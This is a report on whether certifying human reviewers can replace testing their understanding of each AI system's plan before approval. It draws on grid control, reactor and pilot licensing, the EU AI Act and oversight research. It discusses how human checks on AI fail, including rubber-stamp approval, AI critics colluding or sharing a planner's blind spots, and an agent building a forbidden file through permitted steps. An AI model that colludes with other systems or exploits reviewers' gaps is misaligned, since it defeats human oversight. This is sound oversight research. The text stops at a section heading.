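# Certifying Reviewers or Testing Their Understanding of Each AI Plan

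## What certification and plan-specific tests each establish

When a person must approve an AI system's plan before it is carried out, an organisation can check that reviewer in two ways. It can certify them once as competent for a class of work, based on examinations and experience, as states do with reactor operators and airline pilots. Or it can test them on each plan and disregard their approval if they don't understand it. The difference matters most when the plan is unlike anything the reviewer trained on.

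Suppose an engineer is certified to run the control room of a high-voltage grid, and one of her lines is forecast to overload tomorrow afternoon. An AI system proposes rerouting the power. The plan is to open two other lines, split the busbars (heavy conductors where several lines meet) at three substations, and restore everything by evening in a different order. She has done each of these operations many times, but never together, and she cannot say why the sixth step has to come before the seventh. She must answer within twenty minutes.

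The case is invented, but its elements are real. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that grid operators increasingly regard such rerouting as a cheap alternative to cutting generation or disconnecting customers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes a tool called GridOptions, which recommends remedies for congestion up to a day ahead and leaves the operator in full control. It also notes that AI support in these control rooms was still at an early stage.

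The engineer's certificate is good evidence that she can understand plans of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that she understands this particular plan, since she may have stopped reading at step four. Conversely, a colleague who had spent all day on this plan might understand it perfectly but be unable to follow the next one.

Some professional software developers are qualified to review code in general but don't understand the particular code they accept. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for accepting AI-written code before anyone can explain or safely modify it. One developer admitted, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." Delivery pressure and hard-to-follow code both contributed. Remarks like this show that the practice exists but don't show how common it is.

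### The two checks

The *planner* is the AI system that proposes a plan, and the *reviewer* is the person whose approval the plan needs. *Certification* is a formal decision, based on examinations and experience, that a person is competent for a class of work. A licence is a certification that the state issues. A person's *repertoire* is the range of situations they have trained for and been examined on. A *plan-specific test* establishes whether a reviewer understands the plan awaiting approval.

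*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for something similar to a plan-specific test. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI research, much of which an AI may have written, and question the people responsible for it as examiners would at a thesis defence. They ask what the work does, why it was designed that way, what it depends on and how it fails. The people may use AI tools to find their way around the work but not to produce answers. One critical gap is enough to fail the audit, and a failure halts the release of anything that depends on the work. These audits sample work that people have already accepted, whereas a plan-specific test applies to every plan and takes place before acceptance. The audits also examine a team jointly, so a team passes if, for each important aspect of the work,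 someone in the room can answer.

### Where the human approval sits

The setting comes from the open agency model, which Eric Drexler wrote about while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Drexler proposes dividing planning and action among people and separate AI systems, much as a large organisation divides its work, whereas much thinking about AI risk assumes a single powerful agent that forms its own plans internally and acts on them. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out four roles. Generative models compete to propose plans and critiques of them. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then execute the chosen plan in bounded steps, and other AI systems monitor progress and report to people.

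Choosing is thus the role in which a person decides what will happen. Little is lost by refusing a plan at this stage, because most proposals are discarded anyway. The person also has a plan to read, because it must be described in a form that other systems can act on, whereas a single agent's plan might remain hidden inside the agent. Drexler allows in a footnote that people can interpret these descriptions only "with caveats", and adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. That advice is sensible, but it assumes the reviewer can recognize a poor explanation even when it is fluent.

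A reviewer need not grasp every detail of a plan, but does need to understand some of it, even after AI critics have checked it. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands everything about the mission, because trust rests on the whole structure rather than any one part. But a structure of checks protects only to the extent that its parts fail in different ways. Drexler lists similarity between AI systems, such as a shared history, among the conditions that help them collude, and even without collusion, critics with the same blind spot as the planner would miss the same flaw. A reviewer who approves whatever the critics have passed cannot catch it either. If the reviewer would have approved the plan whatever it contained, people have kept the role of choosing in name only. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso,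 2026) defines such approval, which is "invariant to content", as a rubber stamp.

Something like this division of labour is already in use. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the outputs. They note that this definition does not require the person to understand the outputs.

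### From competence to a sound decision

To make a sound decision about an AI plan, a reviewer must be competent to understand plans of that kind. She must also read the plan, understand it, judge correctly whether it should go ahead, and be free to refuse it. A bad plan can get through if any of these conditions is not met.

| Link | How it can break | Does certification test it? | Does a plan-specific test? |
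|---|---|---|---|
| Able to understand | The plan lies outside her repertoire | Yes, within the repertoire | For this plan only |
| Reads the plan | Haste, fatigue, trust in the machine | No | Indirectly: without reading it she should fail |
| Understands it | An obscure explanation, a dependency she overlooks | No | Yes |
| Judges it correctly | She sees what will happen and misjudges the risk | In part, on examination cases | Only if the test also asks for a verdict |
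| Free to refuse | No authority, or a refusal that nobody acts on | No | No |

A certificate can only be used to predict the later links. How well an examination score predicts performance in the real task is its *criterion validity*. If this is high, an employer can infer a good deal from a certificate about how its holder reads and judges plans at work. But doing well on one problem only weakly predicts how the same person does on the next, a finding known as *case specificity*. This limits plan-specific tests too, since passing a test on one plan is poor evidence of how well a reviewer will understand another.

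Reading the plan is the link that a capable machine weakens most. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition in which people use that output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The engineer in the example may be able to follow the switching sequence but skip reading it because the last forty recommendations were fine.

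Understanding is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough. Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to have "epistemic access", or sufficient knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what they would do. This knowledge may have gaps as long as the overseer can still achieve the purpose of the oversight. A test built to this standard would require the engineer to identify which line overloads if the fourth switching operation fails, but not to recompute the power flows.

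A plan-specific test is also limited by the description it is based on. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides an overseer's monitoring into three requirements: the relevant information is available, the overseer notices it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. If the planner's write-up omits a risk and the examiner draws the questions from it, a reviewer can answer every question correctly and still approve a dangerous plan. The examiner therefore needs a source of questions other than the planner.

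High comprehension scores can also accompany poor decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension and judgement separately in 80 volunteers who approved or denied an AI agent's actions. The group with the most helpful of four interfaces scored 81.7% on comprehension but approved 29 of the 120 requests it should have refused. These are group figures, so they do not show whether the people who understood a request were the ones who wrongly approved it. They are still reason enough not to treat a correct answer about a plan as a correct decision on it.

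Neither certification nor a plan-specific test establishes whether a reviewer is free to refuse a plan. Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer have causal power over the outcome, and they warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Gaube and colleagues also require that the overseer be willing to act and that intervention be feasible at the time. This link is not fully separate from the earlier ones. In the drone-oversight experiment of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one. The finding is about what people felt rather than what they knew, but an engineer who expects management to overrule her has little reason to study the plan closely.

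### Three degrees of novelty

A *novel plan* is one whose workings or risks fall outside the reviewer's repertoire. Novelty is a matter of degree, and a plan that is routine for one engineer may be novel to another with the same certificate.

The least novel plan is a new instance of a known kind. The engineer has opened this line in training to relieve the same overload, and today the load is slightly different. The plan is still within her repertoire, just as a new day's traffic is within a driver's.

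The rerouting plan belongs to the next category, new combinations of known parts. Forty switches on a power grid, each either open or closed, have 2^40 possible settings, or about 1.1 trillion, and no training course covers more than a tiny fraction of them. *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives* (2025) describes this combinatorial complexity as a major challenge for both grid operators and their software. A combination can carry a risk that none of its parts carries alone. Hossain and colleagues give an example from office work. A user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks permission to send the auditor a file. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Someone who knows every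 rule about tools and recipients will still approve the request unless they connect the file to the steps that produced it.

The most novel kind of plan rests on principles the reviewer has never met. Suppose the planner proposes to keep the grid stable with a control scheme it devised itself, which appears in no textbook. The engineer may lack the concepts to understand it, and reading the plan more carefully will not supply them. Bodkin and colleagues have a similar problem in mind when they object that existing regimes, such as those for nuclear operators, certify understanding of engineered systems whose theoretical principles are well understood, whereas the most advanced AI systems are less well understood. The objection is stronger for AI research than for the grid, where the physics stays the same whoever draws up the plan. It applies to the engineer only when the plan includes something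 that the physics she knows does not cover.

Nobody can count on knowing in advance how unfamiliar a plan's principles are. A plan that looks like a familiar combination may depend on an unfamiliar principle at one step, and the reviewers least able to recognise that principle are also the least likely to flag it.

### What substitution would mean

An *unsafe approval* is the approval of a plan or action that the reviewer should have refused, given what a competent person could have found out at the time. Whether the plan later succeeds or fails by luck doesn't matter. The unsafe approval rate is the share of plans that should be refused but that reviewers approve, out of all plans that should be refused. Certification can substitute for the plan-specific test if dropping the test leaves this rate about the same.

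The comparison is between two arrangements with equally certified reviewers and the same plans. Under one, the certificate is enough for an approval to count. Under the other, the reviewer must also pass a test on the plan. Write U_c for the unsafe approval rate with certification alone and U_ct for the rate with the test added. Substitution then means

U_c − U_ct ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest increase that the organisation is willing to accept, fixed before anyone looks at the results. Whether the test could replace the certificate is a separate question.

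The test can lower U_ct in two ways. It voids the approvals of reviewers who fail, and it may make reviewers read more carefully because they know it is coming. Bodkin and colleagues expect their audits to encourage care in the same way, and cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A surprise quiz after the decision would not make reviewers read more carefully beforehand.

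The unsafe approval rate can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a rate of zero. Hossain and colleagues therefore also report the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable proposals that people approve. In an invented example, a test cuts approvals of unsafe plans from 30 in 100 to 15, and approvals of sound plans from 90 in 100 to 45. The unsafe rate has halved, but cancelling half of all approvals at random would have the same effect. A gap between U_c and U_ct counts as evidence of added understanding only if a general rise in refusals cannot explain it.

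Showing that two results are "about the same" is also difficult, because a study that finds no clear difference may have been too small to detect one. Hossain and colleagues compared two interfaces that showed identical facts in different arrangements. They estimated that one led to 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. That result is compatible with either a large benefit or none. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a study would need roughly 1,200 unsafe plans under each arrangement to show that one rate near 25% is no more than five points above another, with an 80% chance of success and a 2.5% risk of a false claim. Even that number assumes independent decisions, and decisions by the same reviewer are not independent.

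The inequality may also hold for some plans and fail for others. If most of an organisation's plans were new instances of known kinds, estimates pooled across all its plans would mostly reflect those, and the organisation would learn little about the plans for which it most needed an answer. U_c and U_ct therefore need separate estimates for each degree of novelty.

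## How reactor operators and airline pilots are licensed, and what is checked for unusual jobs

The licences of reactor operators and airline pilots are among the most demanding that any state issues, so they are a good case for judging how far a certificate can be relied on. Both regimes add a further check when a job is unusual. These checks are the closest established equivalent to a plan-specific test, though most of them check something other than understanding.

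### How an operator earns a reactor licence

Anyone who works the controls of a US power reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rules are in Part 55 of the energy title of the federal code, published online as eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*. A licensed operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. The senior operator is more like a reviewer, because much of the job is deciding whether someone else's next step should go ahead.

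The plant that wants to employ the applicant provides the training. A class typically lasts about 18 months, judging by *NUREG-1021 Revision 12* (2021), a set of NRC slides on the current examination standards. Plants may request the outline of their written examination up to 18 months ahead, a limit the NRC based on the usual length of a class. Working from a list of tasks, trainers analyse the job, derive learning objectives, teach and test trainees on those objectives, and revise the course based on how its graduates perform. Before applying, a trainee must also carry out at least five significant control manipulations, on the reactor or its simulator, that change the power level or the reactivity (the balance that determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away).

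Examiners draw a representative selection of questions for the written examination from the subjects listed in Part 55. It lists 14 for operators, from reactor theory to emergency procedures, and another seven for senior operators. NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021), now in its twelfth revision, contains the instructions for making the selection. An operator answers 75 multiple-choice questions and must get at least 80% right. A senior operator answers another 25 and must score at least 80% overall and 70% on the extra 25. Six of the first 75 questions now cover reactor physics and thermodynamics, which applicants used to face in a separate examination.

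An examiner who sees 60 right answers out of 75 infers how the applicant would have done on the questions left out. The inference is reasonably good. If the questions were drawn at random, an applicant who could answer 85% of all possible questions would pass about nine times in ten, and one who could answer 75% would pass about one time in five. But the score doesn't show how the applicant would do on a subject that nobody listed, because no question on it could have been drawn.

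The operating test has a walk-through and a simulator part. In the walk-through, the examiner gives the applicant individual tasks, each with at least two steps that the applicant must get right. In some tasks the usual method fails and the applicant has to find another, and at least one of those tasks must be new or modified. In the simulator, applicants work in a replica of their own control room while instruments and components fail, until a major event requires them to use the emergency procedures.

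Examiners base the grading on critical tasks, which are actions significant to the safety of the plant and the public, and they agree beforehand on what counts as failing one. NUREG-1021 gives an example of a badly drafted standard that requires the applicant to start a certain pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. The standard sets no lower limit on pressure, so an applicant who started the pump at zero pressure would still have met it.

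A mistake on a critical task loses the applicant three points on each aspect of competence that it affects. A mistake that needlessly triggers the reactor's protection system loses two, and most others lose one. An applicant who makes more than one critical mistake fails the simulator test, a rule that the NRC introduced with Revision 12. If a colleague steps in, the examiner still grades what would have happened without the help. The test grades each operator individually, even though operators work in crews, whereas Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing teams.

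One part of the simulator test comes close to testing whether a person understands a particular situation. An applicant for a senior operator licence must identify which of the plant's technical specifications (the binding limits on how it may run) each failure affects. The NRC tells examiners to ask for an explanation of each event in turn, without hinting at which ones matter, and to ask narrower questions only if the applicant has made a mistake. Applicants lose no marks for a wrong determination if they correct it while there would still have been time to act on it. This would be a reasonable model for questioning the reviewer of an AI plan, but the examiner can ask open questions because he has a scenario guide that gives the right answers.

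### What the licence covers and how operators keep it

A reactor operator's licence covers only the controls it names at one plant. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the employer. To keep the licence active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who works fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming duties.

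An operator who moves to another plant needs another licence. The NRC can waive the examinations for someone with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, and it now accepts 520 hours in the last two years as extensive. The applicant must still have learned the new plant's operating procedures. The NRC thus treats two reactors that work on the same principles as different enough that an operator competent at one may not be competent at the other.

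Reactor operators retrain in cycles of at most 24 months, with a comprehensive written examination, and take an operating test every year. The list of what they must practise, reproduced by the legal reference site FindLaw, has 27 entries. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including startup, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. They practise the other 15 every two years, including a mispositioned control rod, a break in the main steam line and the failure of a nuclear instrument. If the NRC approves, a plant may replace the list with a programme based on its own analysis of the job, but in both cases operators practise events that somebody has anticipated.

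This is a reasonable way to train people. The list includes many of the things that go wrong at reactors, and an operator who has dealt with 27 kinds of trouble has surely learned something that helps with a kind that isn't listed. The regulations don't show how much it helps, which would have to be tested by experiment.

### Plants that do not depend on their operators

A second set of rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes it as an optional framework meant to suit a wider range of reactor technologies. Part 53 sorts plants into two classes, which eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines. At an "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plant, safety may depend on people acting correctly in an accident, and operators need individual licences much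 like those under Part 55. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action, and it must be built so that no credible human error can disable its safety features.

At a self-reliant plant, employees whose jobs may involve manipulating the controls receive a general licence for that plant without having to apply, under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators*. Perkins Coie, another law firm, notes that these "generally licensed" operators replace the individually licensed ones.

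Generally licensed reactor operators still sit examinations. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, the plant must train them, test them on a representative sample of the knowledge and skills they need, retest them periodically, and keep anyone who fails off the job until they pass a retake. The NRC approves the programme in advance, but the plant proposes how often to re-examine people and may waive examinations on terms the NRC has approved. A plant of the other class must re-examine its operators at least every 24 months. NRC staff guidance written for the proposed rule, NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, also covers examination programmes tailored to people's roles at a particular plant.

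The idea behind the two classes is that the state should examine operators more closely when more depends on them. The same idea applies to AI plans with little change. If a reviewer's refusal is what stops a bad plan, she is in the position of an operator at an interaction-dependent plant. An organisation that wanted the lighter regime would have to show that its plans do no serious harm even if the reviewer approves all of them, and in that case it might not need a reviewer.

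Part 53 also requires a plant's staffing plan to describe how the crew on shift will have engineering expertise available in all plant conditions, in case they meet a situation "not covered by procedures or training" (text reprinted on CustomsMobile). This expertise comes from a second person, who must know the plant and hold either a degree in engineering or physical science or a professional engineer's licence. Older plants have had such advisers since soon after the accident at Three Mile Island. The requirement is sensible, because someone who knows the physics may be able to reason about a case for which no procedure exists. But it addresses the limits of the operator's licence by relying on another credential, and nobody tests whether the engineer understands the situation at hand.

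Another provision goes further and lets a plant depart from the conditions of its licence in an emergency, if it must act immediately to protect the public and sees no permitted action that would protect them adequately. A senior operator or a generally licensed operator must approve the departure first. The approver needs only the licence, even though the crew may well never have practised the action. This is a clear case of certification replacing a plan-specific test, presumably because a crew with minutes to act cannot stop for an examination. That reason does not apply to an organisation with a day to consider an AI system's plan, and it applies only partly to the grid engineer, who has twenty minutes.

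The same part of the rules covers load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside instructions to match demand. According to CustomsMobile, this is allowed only if a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with conservative settings can immediately refuse a demand that could endanger safe operation. Any of the three is acceptable because the question is narrow enough for a machine to answer, whereas a reviewer of AI plans is there for questions that a machine can't answer.

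### How pilots qualify for an aircraft and stay qualified

Pilots qualify for a type of aircraft much as operators qualify for a plant. In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating to captain a jet or any large aeroplane, and airline first officers have needed one too since 2013. The applicant answers an examiner's questions about the aircraft's systems and then flies, usually in a simulator, manoeuvres that include an engine failure on take-off and an approach with an engine out. Airlines also run their own training for the aircraft, and the training rules in eCFR require them to keep their teaching material and examinations current for each type they fly and for the variations within a type.

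The checks continue throughout a pilot's career. LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*, which gives Section 121.441 of the aviation title, requires a captain to have passed a proficiency check in the aircraft type within the last 12 months and, within the last six, either a check or an approved simulator course. First officers need a full check less often. The examiner works through a standard list of manoeuvres. If a pilot fails one, the examiner may give extra training during the check and let the pilot repeat it. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* also requires three take-offs and landings in the type within the preceding 90 days.

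Little of this checking happens with passengers on board. The rules on CustomsMobile bar airlines from training or checking people during ordinary operations, with a few exceptions, such as the line check, in which a check pilot observes a captain on a normal flight. The only evidence of how pilots handle emergencies therefore comes from the simulator.

Pilots who are tested on the same manoeuvres every few months become very good at those manoeuvres, which the industry came to see as a weakness as well as a strength. In 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, introduced an alternative, the Advanced Qualification Program. Airlines that join can replace the standard checks with their own, provided they base them on an analysis of what their crews do. Crews fly a complete simulated flight in which things go wrong, and evaluators grade their communication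 and decisions as well as their handling of the aircraft.

In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, published its *Manual of Evidence-based Training*. The manual acknowledges that nobody can foresee every accident. It therefore recommends that airlines use varied scenarios to train and assess general competencies, such as problem solving, situation awareness and workload management, rather than teach pilots to handle particular scenarios. European rules now allow airlines to use this approach in place of the traditional checks.

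This is the most serious attempt in either industry to certify people for situations they have not seen. If it works, it should matter for AI reviewers, because the plans they review will vary more than any fixed list could cover. But an instructor still has to choose the scenarios and recognize a good response, and a pilot with good marks for general problem solving can still misread a particular problem.

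### What both regimes take for granted

A reactor operator's licence can last six years because the reactor will be much the same throughout. Changes to the plant are slow and documented, and retraining covers them. NUREG-1021 has guidelines for freezing a plant's procedures before an examination so that the questions still match the plant. Aircraft types are similarly stable, but an AI planner may not be. Its developer can replace the underlying model several times in one licence period, and a reviewer who has learned where the old model tended to go wrong may know little about the new one.

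Both regimes also need a simulator that behaves like the machine, and meeting the nuclear rules for this takes a lot of work. A simulator that applicants use for their required control manipulations must have models that replicate the reactor's most recent load of fuel. The plant must test the simulator throughout its use and correct any discrepancies. Before an examination, the plant gives the NRC's chief examiner a list of significant differences between the simulator and the reactor. But eCFR requires the simulator to respond correctly only to conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond".

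Aviation ran into that last limit with stall training. For decades the FAA did not require simulators to reproduce a full stall, in which the wing loses lift, because crews trained to recover at the first warning. When it decided that crews should practise full stalls, it also had to change the simulator standards, which it did in 2016. Until then, an instructor who took a simulator beyond the first warning could have been teaching crews how the software behaved rather than how the aircraft would.

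The grid engineer is comparatively well placed here. Her control room has software that calculates power flows, and the physics holds even for a switching sequence nobody has tried. She could run the AI system's plan through the software and see which lines overload. If the plan relied on a control scheme the AI system had invented, the software would need a model of that scheme, and the AI system would be the obvious source for it.

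The grading rules depend on examiners knowing the right answer. A mistake is a departure from an established standard, such as a procedure, a learning objective or a regulation. Every critical task must have a "success path", so applicants never face a situation they cannot resolve. Examiners who reuse a major event from the last two examinations must alter something so that it unfolds differently, but the applicant's new course of action must still fall within the emergency procedures.

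The NRC allows for mistakes that nobody predicted. If an applicant does something that would lead to a general emergency, the most serious class of reactor accident, the examiner can define a critical task after the fact and mark it failed. The examiner doesn't need a complete list of wrong answers in advance, because the simulator shows what each action leads to. An examiner could test reviewers in a similar way on plans that have no model answer, by asking them what a step will do and then simulating it. Without a trustworthy simulation, which much AI research lacks, an examiner who doesn't understand the plan has nothing to check the answers against.

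### Extra checks for one job

The FAA designates some airports as special because of their terrain, obstructions, or complex approach and departure procedures, and it does not accept a type rating as sufficient for flying there. Under Section 121.445, the captain or first officer must have flown into and out of the airport within the last 12 months, or the captain must have qualified by pictorial means that the FAA accepts. The requirement does not apply when the cloud ceiling is high enough and visibility is at least three miles. The rule is well designed because it targets the particular job and adjusts to how hard the job is that day. However, it establishes only exposure. A captain can qualify because the first officer landed there last spring, without anyone testing what the captain knows about the terrain.

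Variants of an aircraft raise a similar problem, because a manufacturer can sell several under one type rating. Pilots who move between them take differences training, which the FAA grades from A to E. At level A the pilot reads about the change. Level B adds instruction such as a computer course, levels C and D call for training devices, and level E requires a full simulator or the aircraft. The FAA sets the level of checking separately and requires no check for the smallest differences. At the higher levels, the checks test understanding of the variant, not of a particular flight. They also depend on someone having noticed which differences matter, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of a failure to do so.

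The dispatch release is the closest match in aviation to approving a plan. Before each scheduled US airline flight, a dispatcher, who also holds an FAA certificate, prepares this document, which lists the destination, alternate airports, minimum fuel and weather. Under Section 121.663, the captain and the dispatcher must both sign it, and may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely. A related rule requires the dispatcher to be thoroughly familiar with the weather on the route.

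This process has much of what an AI approval needs. The plan is specific, two qualified people look at it from different positions, and either can refuse. But the process produces no evidence that they understood the plan. Nobody asks the captain why the alternate airport is where it is or how the fuel figure allows for the headwind. By the definitions in the first section, this is certification alone, applied twice. That may well be adequate for flights, since nearly all of them are new instances of a known kind. The captain also has a better reason to read the plan than most reviewers of AI plans will have, because he will be on the aircraft.

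Reactors sometimes undergo tests that the crew has rarely or never performed, and for these the nuclear industry checks both the plan and the people. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, governs the plan. If the plant's safety analysis does not describe a test, the plant can proceed without NRC approval only after evaluating the test in writing against a list of criteria. These include whether the test would raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally and whether it could cause a type of accident that the safety analysis has not considered. If the test meets any of the criteria, the plant must get the NRC's approval first.

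The pattern for the people involved comes from 1991 recommendations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, titled *Conduct of Infrequently Performed Tests or Evolutions*. A senior manager takes responsibility for overseeing the test. The crew gets a briefing on the test's purpose, how the plant should respond, what could go wrong and when they must stop. They often also rehearse the test in the simulator in the days before, which the industry calls just-in-time training.

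An employer learns more from the rehearsal than from any of the other checks. The operators carry out the actual plan on a model of their own plant, and they can find out what happens if step seven comes before step six. The rehearsal would amount to a plan-specific test if an instructor graded it and could keep a crew that failed away from the reactor. But briefings and rehearsals usually have no pass mark. A supervisor who dislikes what he sees can postpone the reactor test, but the operators don't have to demonstrate anything before it begins. A crew that rehearses only the expected course may also learn the sequence of steps without learning the reasons for it.

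| Check | When it applies | What the person must do | Does it test understanding of this job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special airport qualification | Flights to designated airports, except in good weather | Have a recent visit in the crew, or study pictures of the airport | No, it records exposure |
| Differences training | Moving to another variant of the aircraft | Anything from reading a bulletin to flying a simulator | At the higher levels, for the variant but not for the flight |
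| Dispatch release | Every scheduled airline flight | Sign, if they believe the flight is safe | No, it records assent |
| Emergency departure from a reactor's licence conditions | Immediate danger to the public | Approve, as a licensed operator | No, it records assent |
| Briefing before an infrequent reactor test | Tests that the crew seldom performs | Attend, and usually discuss the test | Informally, without a pass mark |
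| Simulator rehearsal before such a test | The same tests, often | Carry out the plan on the simulator | Yes, if somebody grades it |

Regulators and plants require extra checks for unusual jobs, which is evidence that a good licence isn't enough for every job. It is weaker evidence that the checks work, because airlines and reactors are safe for many reasons and nobody has compared the same flights or tests with and without the checks.

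### What the European AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act has rough counterparts to certification and to the test of understanding, but neither has an exam. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. It is debatable whether a planner that recommends switching sequences is a safety component, because a grid operator could describe the same software as a tool for saving money.

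Article 26, the Act's counterpart to certification, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The inclusion of authority is welcome, since an overseer without it cannot refuse. But the Act does not define the necessary competence, so an inspector applying Article 26 has no equivalent of the subject lists, pass mark and simulator grading scheme available to an inspector at a nuclear plant.

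Article 14 comes closer to addressing the plan itself. It requires the company that builds a high-risk system to supply it to users in a form that lets the overseer understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it misbehaves, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. A plan-specific test would measure whether the overseer interprets the output correctly, but the company only has to make correct interpretation possible. Nobody has to check the overseer's interpretation of a particular output before the overseer acts on it.

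In one case the Act does require a check on each output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera, the user may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities where they consider this rule disproportionate. Like the dispatch release, the rule requires two qualified judgements on a specific case. It is somewhat stronger because the two people must verify the match separately, but neither has to show how they reached their view. Comparing two faces also hardly varies from case to case, unlike reviewing AI plans.

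None of these duties applies yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other European law already regulates, such as machinery.

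There is no settled way to test compliance. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments on actual overseers, which could show it but are expensive and depend heavily on the setting. The paper also asks when a test would need repeating. Reactor operators take an operating test every year, which suits a machine that changes slowly. For an AI planner, it would make more sense to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, but the expense would then become a serious objection.

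A checklist is attractive because an inspector can complete it from documents, such as training records and job descriptions that give an overseer the power to refuse. But an organisation could satisfy every item while its overseers approved everything put in front of them. To test for this, the inspector could slip some outputs that ought to be refused in among the ordinary ones and count how many the overseers approve, which would give a direct estimate of the unsafe approval rate.

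In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so requiring oversight can lend legitimacy to bad systems. He proposes that a government agency should have to show evidence that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. This would at least stop organisations from treating the presence of a trained person as proof of control, but it would be slow. An agency could also object that it cannot study how its staff oversee a system it is not yet allowed to use, although a trial on past cases would answer much of that objection.

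Both proposals face the same difficulty as reactor examiners. An inspector can plant only the kinds of flaw he already knows about, and a trial on past cases contains only the kinds of plan that have already come up. A good result would show that the overseers catch familiar errors in familiar plans, but someone would still have to question them about any novel plan.

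## What a certificate can predict about one unfamiliar plan

An examination only samples cases from a domain, so an engineer's score may predict how well she will do over her next thousand cases without reliably predicting how well she will do on any one of them. An employer deciding whether to rely on her approval of an AI system's plan needs to know how well she reviewed that particular plan.

### What an examination score predicts

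Suppose all the candidates work through the same n cases. Their scores differ for two reasons. Some candidates are better across the whole domain, and these differences contribute a variance (a measure of spread) of P. Candidates also have different strengths and weaknesses. For example, one might do well on transformer faults and badly on voltage control, while another does the reverse. On any single case, these differences contribute a variance of C.

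Strong and weak spots tend to cancel when the examiner averages over many cases, which shrinks their contribution from C to C/n. An examination's *reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between people:

reliability = P/(P + C/n).

With P = 0.2, C = 0.8 and 16 cases, C/n is 0.05 and the reliability is 0.2/0.25, or 0.80, so a second examination with 16 different cases would rank the candidates in much the same order.

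On a single new case nothing cancels, so the variance is P + C, which is 1. The score and the new case have only the stable part in common, and therefore

correlation = P/√((P + C/n)(P + C)) = 0.2/√(0.25 × 1) = 0.40.

If results follow a normal distribution, a candidate who scores in the top half on the first examination has about an 80% chance of doing so on the second, but only a 63% chance on the new case. A longer examination would predict the new case only slightly better. Even with an unlimited number of cases, the correlation between the examination score and performance on the new case would reach only 0.45, because each person's performance varies so much from case to case.

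If certified engineers handle 95% of the cases in their domain well, an employer can be fairly confident about any of them on any case, even if their scores correlate so weakly with performance on individual cases that they hardly help to predict who will fail on which. For most work, the average that a certificate provides is enough.

For a plan outside the domain, the employer cannot rely on the average either, because the formulas assume that the new case comes from the same pool as the examination cases.

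### How much success on one case carries over to the next

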